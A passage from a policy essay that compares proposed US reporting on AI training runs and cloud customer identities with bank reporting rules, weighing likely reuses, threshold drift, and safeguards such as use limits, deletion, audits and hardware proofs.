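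Developers are also better placed than bank customers to resist reuse of the reports, because a developer would know exactly what it had filed and could afford to go to court over it.

Identity records are more like bank records. The January 2024 proposal would have made cloud firms track the identities of all their customers and verify those of the foreign ones, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. An Ohio teacher renting a server for a school website would have had to give her details under a rule aimed at foreign hackers. For a company's account, the cloud firm would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it, according to Greenberg Traurig. Egan and Heim, whose scheme covers only very large customers, suggest collecting each owner's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number.

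Cloud firms would keep most of these records themselves, so an investigator would have to know which firm to ask, just as investigators once had to guess where a suspect banked. A rule like section 314(a) would remove that obstacle.

Cloud customers also have a legal protection that *Miller* denied to bank customers. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud firms, argued that the January proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud firms from giving the government a customer's name, address or payment details without legal process, such as a subpoena. No court ruled on the argument, because Commerce never finished the rule. The argument applies only to rules that the executive branch makes on its own, and Congress could write an exception into a reporting law.

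### How likely is each reuse?

The estimates below assume that Congress gives BIS the training-run reports and access to the identity records, with an ordinary confidentiality rule but no strict limit on how the information is used. They cover the first five years and are judgements, not calculations.

| Reuse | Chance for training-run reports | Chance for identity records |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | 95% | Over 95% |
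| Industrial policy | 85% | 30% |
| Criminal investigation of companies | 60% | 90% |
| Surveillance of individuals | 5% | 50% |

Reuse for **export control** is close to certain. BIS already has to work out who is using advanced chips abroad, and its staff would be unlikely to ignore reports that helped them do so. If a company had bought 20,000 chips and reported a cluster of 12,000, an export control officer would want to know where the other 8,000 were. Some designs for reporting already include this use. Egan and Heim list seven factors that might make a cloud customer "high-risk", and six concern sanctions lists, export restrictions, foreign ties or unexplained funding. Only the seventh, a request for far more compute than the leading models need, bears directly on dangerous AI. The main uncertainty is whether the United States will keep restricting chip sales to China, since it has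 begun to approve more of them.

**Industrial policy** is a nearly as likely use, since the 2024 proposal in the Federal Register already stated it as a purpose, though outsiders might never find out that reports were being used this way. Much of this use would be harmless, such as adding up chips by state to plan power lines. It would be more troubling if officials used one company's training plans to decide which of its competitors to support. Identity records are less useful here because planners usually need only totals.

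**Criminal investigation of companies** is a likely reuse (moderate confidence). The first cases would probably involve smuggling and lying in the reports. Fraud might follow. If a start-up told investors that it was training a model on 50,000 chips but reported 8,000 to the government, prosecutors would want to see the report. Such cases would be rare because few companies would file, and prosecutors could often subpoena the same facts from the company or its cloud firm. They already subpoena cloud billing records, and better identity records would make those subpoenas more productive.

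**Surveillance of individuals** here means searching for people, for instance because of their politics or immigration status, without reasonable suspicion that they committed a serious crime. Training-run reports would be nearly useless for this, but identity records could show who pays for a protest group's website and where that person logs in. Federal agents sought this sort of information about groups in Minneapolis. The 50% estimate is the least certain in the table and assumes that the law covers ordinary cloud customers. If the law covered only those renting enough compute to train a frontier model, the chance would fall to perhaps 10%, since the records would include very few private individuals.

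### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed reporting threshold can cover more and more people as inflation lowers its real value. Adjusted for inflation, the $10,000 threshold would have been $72,880 by 2023, according to GAO, so banks were by then reporting transactions worth as little as about $1,370 in 1972 dollars. The number of currency transaction reports has risen by about 62% since fiscal 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. GAO found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of these reports, according to a letter to FinCEN from leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026).

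Many politicians now want to raise the threshold. In the 2020 Act, Congress told FinCEN to review it. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025), a Senate bill would raise it to $30,000, less than half its original value in real terms, and adjust it for inflation every five years. The House committee advanced a similar bill in 2026, and that September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

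Yet in the same month, FinCEN was requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Some attempts to lower a threshold fail. FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller international transfers (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

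A compute threshold would drift much faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, while spending on the hardware grows about threefold. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of roughly 1.5 a year for better hardware and longer runs:

4.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.5

If all of this came from better hardware, the price of a fixed number of operations would fall to a seventh in about five years. The actual fall is somewhat slower, because longer runs account for part of the factor. Inflation took fifty-one years to cut the real value of the $10,000 threshold to a seventh.

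Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost $50 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $240 million at the same rate. By 2030, 10^26 operations might cost between $14 million and $30 million, which many companies besides the AI giants could afford.

Epoch AI also projected how many notable models will have passed 10^26 operations. Its central projection was about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030). The first such model it knew of was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. One developer may train several of these models. If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same as in the list of 33, 235 models would mean about 85 developers. That is far fewer than the number of banks, but many times the number of developers that prompted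 the rule.

If Anthropic is right that dangerous models will need less compute over time, regulators will also have a good safety reason to lower a fixed threshold. Inflation has lowered the real value of the $10,000 reporting threshold without any such reason. Egan and Heim would also let the government raise the compute threshold if society becomes better at managing the risks. Others have proposed lowering it whenever a model matches the earlier state of the art with less compute.

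Congress could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's central projection, only about eleven notable models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. A threshold of one-tenth would keep the number of reporting companies small, but it would exempt models with capabilities that had seemed frightening a few years earlier.

### Is banking a model or a warning?

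*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for applying bank-style checks to compute. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that could stop anyone from training an AI model above a set limit. Governments would register advanced chips, track their ownership and make cloud firms verify the identity of large customers. The paper calls these identity checks "a natural extension" of the know-your-customer rule's success in finance. Cloud firms would also check customers against OFAC's sanctions list and report suspicious activity.

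They say little in that passage about what the success consists of. They cite the Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failing to follow the rules as a sign of how seriously governments can enforce them. A fine of that size may frighten other banks, but it is also evidence that a very large bank had failed to carry out the checks. Egan and Heim are more cautious about the precedent. They note that a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, but customers then became more evasive.

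Other supporters of reporting have asked for more of it. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of chips. Chaudhry wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

Critics of customer checks for cloud firms see banking as a warning. SIIA said that banks check customers under long-established national and international law, while cloud firms would be starting almost from nothing. It also argued that a hacker could evade the checks by giving a false name, paying someone else to open the account or using a foreign cloud firm. It estimated that the checks would cost $2.5 billion a year, assuming that cloud firms would spend the same share of their revenue on them as banks had. That assumption is crude, and SIIA has a stake in the outcome because its members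 would pay for the checks, but its argument about evasion doesn't depend on the estimate.

Other objections concern privacy and power. A government that knows who has the chips is better able to decide who may use them. Under one proposal in the Pause Button plan, a chip would stop or slow down after a set number of operations unless an authority renewed its licence. The authority could refuse if the chip was linked to "a disallowed actor" or came under new export controls. A president who disliked an AI company could use this power to put great pressure on it. Supporters can reply that a few AI companies are themselves gaining a dangerous amount of power, and that the public can hardly check that power without knowing what they are building. Both fears are reasonable. Reports alone give the government much less power than licences do, but they would make a licensing system easier to run.

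A third group, which includes Egan and Heim as well as Heim and colleagues, sees reuse as an advantage. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a larger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies. Collecting the same facts once is cheaper than collecting them three times. Reuse might also keep the reporting system going, as it has helped to do with bank reports. Reports on rogue AI could turn up nothing for years, but if export control officers used them every week, the system would still have people to defend its budget.

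### What reuse could cost safety

Banks report on their customers, and the penalties encourage them to report too much. AI developers would mostly report on themselves, so if prosecutors or licensing officials also read the reports, developers would have good reason to say as little as possible.

Companies could avoid reporting some kinds of information more easily than others. A developer would struggle to hide a cluster of 100,000 chips, because the cloud firm, the chip seller and the electricity company all have their own records. It could more easily avoid producing test results. BIS's 2024 proposal covered the results of any red-team tests a company had conducted on whether its model could replicate itself, so a company that had never run such a test would have had no results to report. If an alarming result could lead to a prosecution or a lost export licence, the company's lawyers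 might advise against running the test or writing down much about it, and the reports would then contain little information about the danger they were meant to reveal.

SIIA warned that foreign customers might move their work to foreign cloud firms or to less secure machines of their own. Moving would be fairly easy for a business that needs a few servers but much harder for a developer that needs tens of thousands of scarce chips. So the customers most likely to leave are probably those who matter least for rogue AI, though SIIA may be right that hackers would leave too.

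Reusing the reports could do the most harm internationally. Al Ramiah and colleagues want every maker of advanced chips to report its production and sales to an international registry. They also suggest that governments use the registry to refuse export licences and coordinate trade restrictions. If China joined, it would be giving the United States a list of the chips that American officials were trying to stop it from getting. China would probably either refuse to join or leave its most important data centres off the list. If an AI system escaped from one of those data centres, other governments might learn of it too late.

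Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for inspection between rivals. Its inspectors check nuclear sites in countries that distrust each other, and its findings have led to sanctions. But countries that accept inspections also get access to peaceful nuclear technology. China would get no such benefit from a compute registry that Washington used to take chips away from it.

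Some enforcement is still necessary, because a company that faces no penalty for a false report may well file one. A law could severely punish false or missing reports while forbidding officials to use truthful ones against the company for anything else.

### What could safeguards achieve?

Congress could start with a use limit worded like the tax code's conditions rather than the Bank Secrecy Act's purpose clause. It might let only named officials open a report, and only to investigate a loss of control or another serious safety incident. Courts could exclude the reports from all other cases, and companies could sue over violations. The 2024 drafts were far weaker. The draft for training reports mainly restricted disclosure, and the draft for identity records, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the wide exception in Trump's 2021 order.

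A strict limit would stop BIS from routinely consulting safety reports in licensing decisions. BIS could still demand the same facts under its export control powers, and Congress could still add exceptions after a crisis, as it did with census records in 1942. A strict limit could also require a safety official to keep quiet after learning from a report that a company was about to send chips to a hostile army, which few people would want. Congress could allow disclosure with a court order for a short list of serious crimes, although such lists tend to grow.

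**Minimal reports** are harder to get around, because nobody can reuse information that the government never received. A report on a training run needs the cluster's location and size, the operations used, the dates, the safety test results and an emergency contact. It doesn't need the owners' birth dates or home addresses. A cloud firm could verify that a large customer is a real legal entity, keep the evidence and tell the government only that the customer had passed. Limiting reports in this way would prevent most surveillance of individuals. It would do little to stop officials from using the reports for industrial policy, because they would still contain the size and location of clusters. A later administration could also add questions to the form.

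**An agency separate from BIS** would change who reads the reports day to day. Its staff would depend on developers' candour, so they would have reason to resist requests from other departments, as the Census Bureau and the IRS sometimes have. But the IRS still gave ICE tens of thousands of addresses after their departments signed an agreement. If the new agency were inside the Commerce Department, it would answer to the same secretary as BIS. The new agency would also have to compete with BIS for the few people who understand both AI hardware and government.

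**Expiry dates** can apply to the law or to the data. If the law lapsed after four years, its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it, as supporters of the surveillance powers in Title II of the USA PATRIOT Act had to. The programme could not continue just because nobody acted to end it, but legislators could easily use the renewal bill to add new purposes. An expiry date is much weaker if officials can extend it themselves, as FinCEN did with the Minnesota transfer order.

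Deleting old reports would be more useful. If the Treasury had destroyed bank reports after five years, intelligence analysts in 2001 could not have searched a form from 1994. Governments can delete reports when they want to. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announces that FinCEN will delete the ownership information that Americans had already filed, but the administration opposed that reporting rule itself. Deletion could also make it harder to investigate an escaped AI system, because investigators might need to know who trained a similar model six years earlier.

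**Outside audits** would mainly expose unannounced reuse. In the 2020 Act, Congress required FinCEN and other agencies to publish statistics on how they use bank reports. Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, told Congress that these statistics were "nowhere to be found". GAO, which does not depend on the reports for its own work, was able to measure how many of the cash reports investigators had looked at. An auditor for compute reports would need a log of every time an official opened one, and Congress could require that access be suspended automatically if the audit was late. But even a good audit happens after the reuse, and it cannot stop reuse that the law permits.

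**Technical proofs** might one day let a developer show that it had stayed below a limit while disclosing almost nothing else. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Engineers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor, which would count the operations that went into each part of a model and pass the count to the next chip as a digital receipt. The developer could then add up the receipts for the finished model and prove to an inspector that the total was below 10^26 operations, without revealing the data, the code or perhaps even the total.

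An agency that received only a "yes" or "no" would have very little to reuse, so such a limited answer could protect trade secrets and make inspection more acceptable to China. But the hardware doesn't exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to take several more years of research. A simpler version that relies on updates to the chips' built-in software could be ready sooner but would be easier to defeat. A developer might also split a large run into pieces that each stay below the limit.

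The design has another weakness that better engineering would not remove. Its supporters want the second processor to be flexible enough to enforce many kinds of rule, so whoever controls its updates could make it check for a lower limit, or for a licence that the government denies to certain companies. Purpose expansion would then require a software update instead of a new reporting form. An open design that several governments had to approve would make this harder, because no government could change the rule alone.

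A proof also cannot reveal much about a system already running on a few hundred stolen chips, since that system might never approach the limit. Smuggled chips might have no working second processor. To find smuggled chips, investigators would still need shipping documents, electricity records and bank reports.
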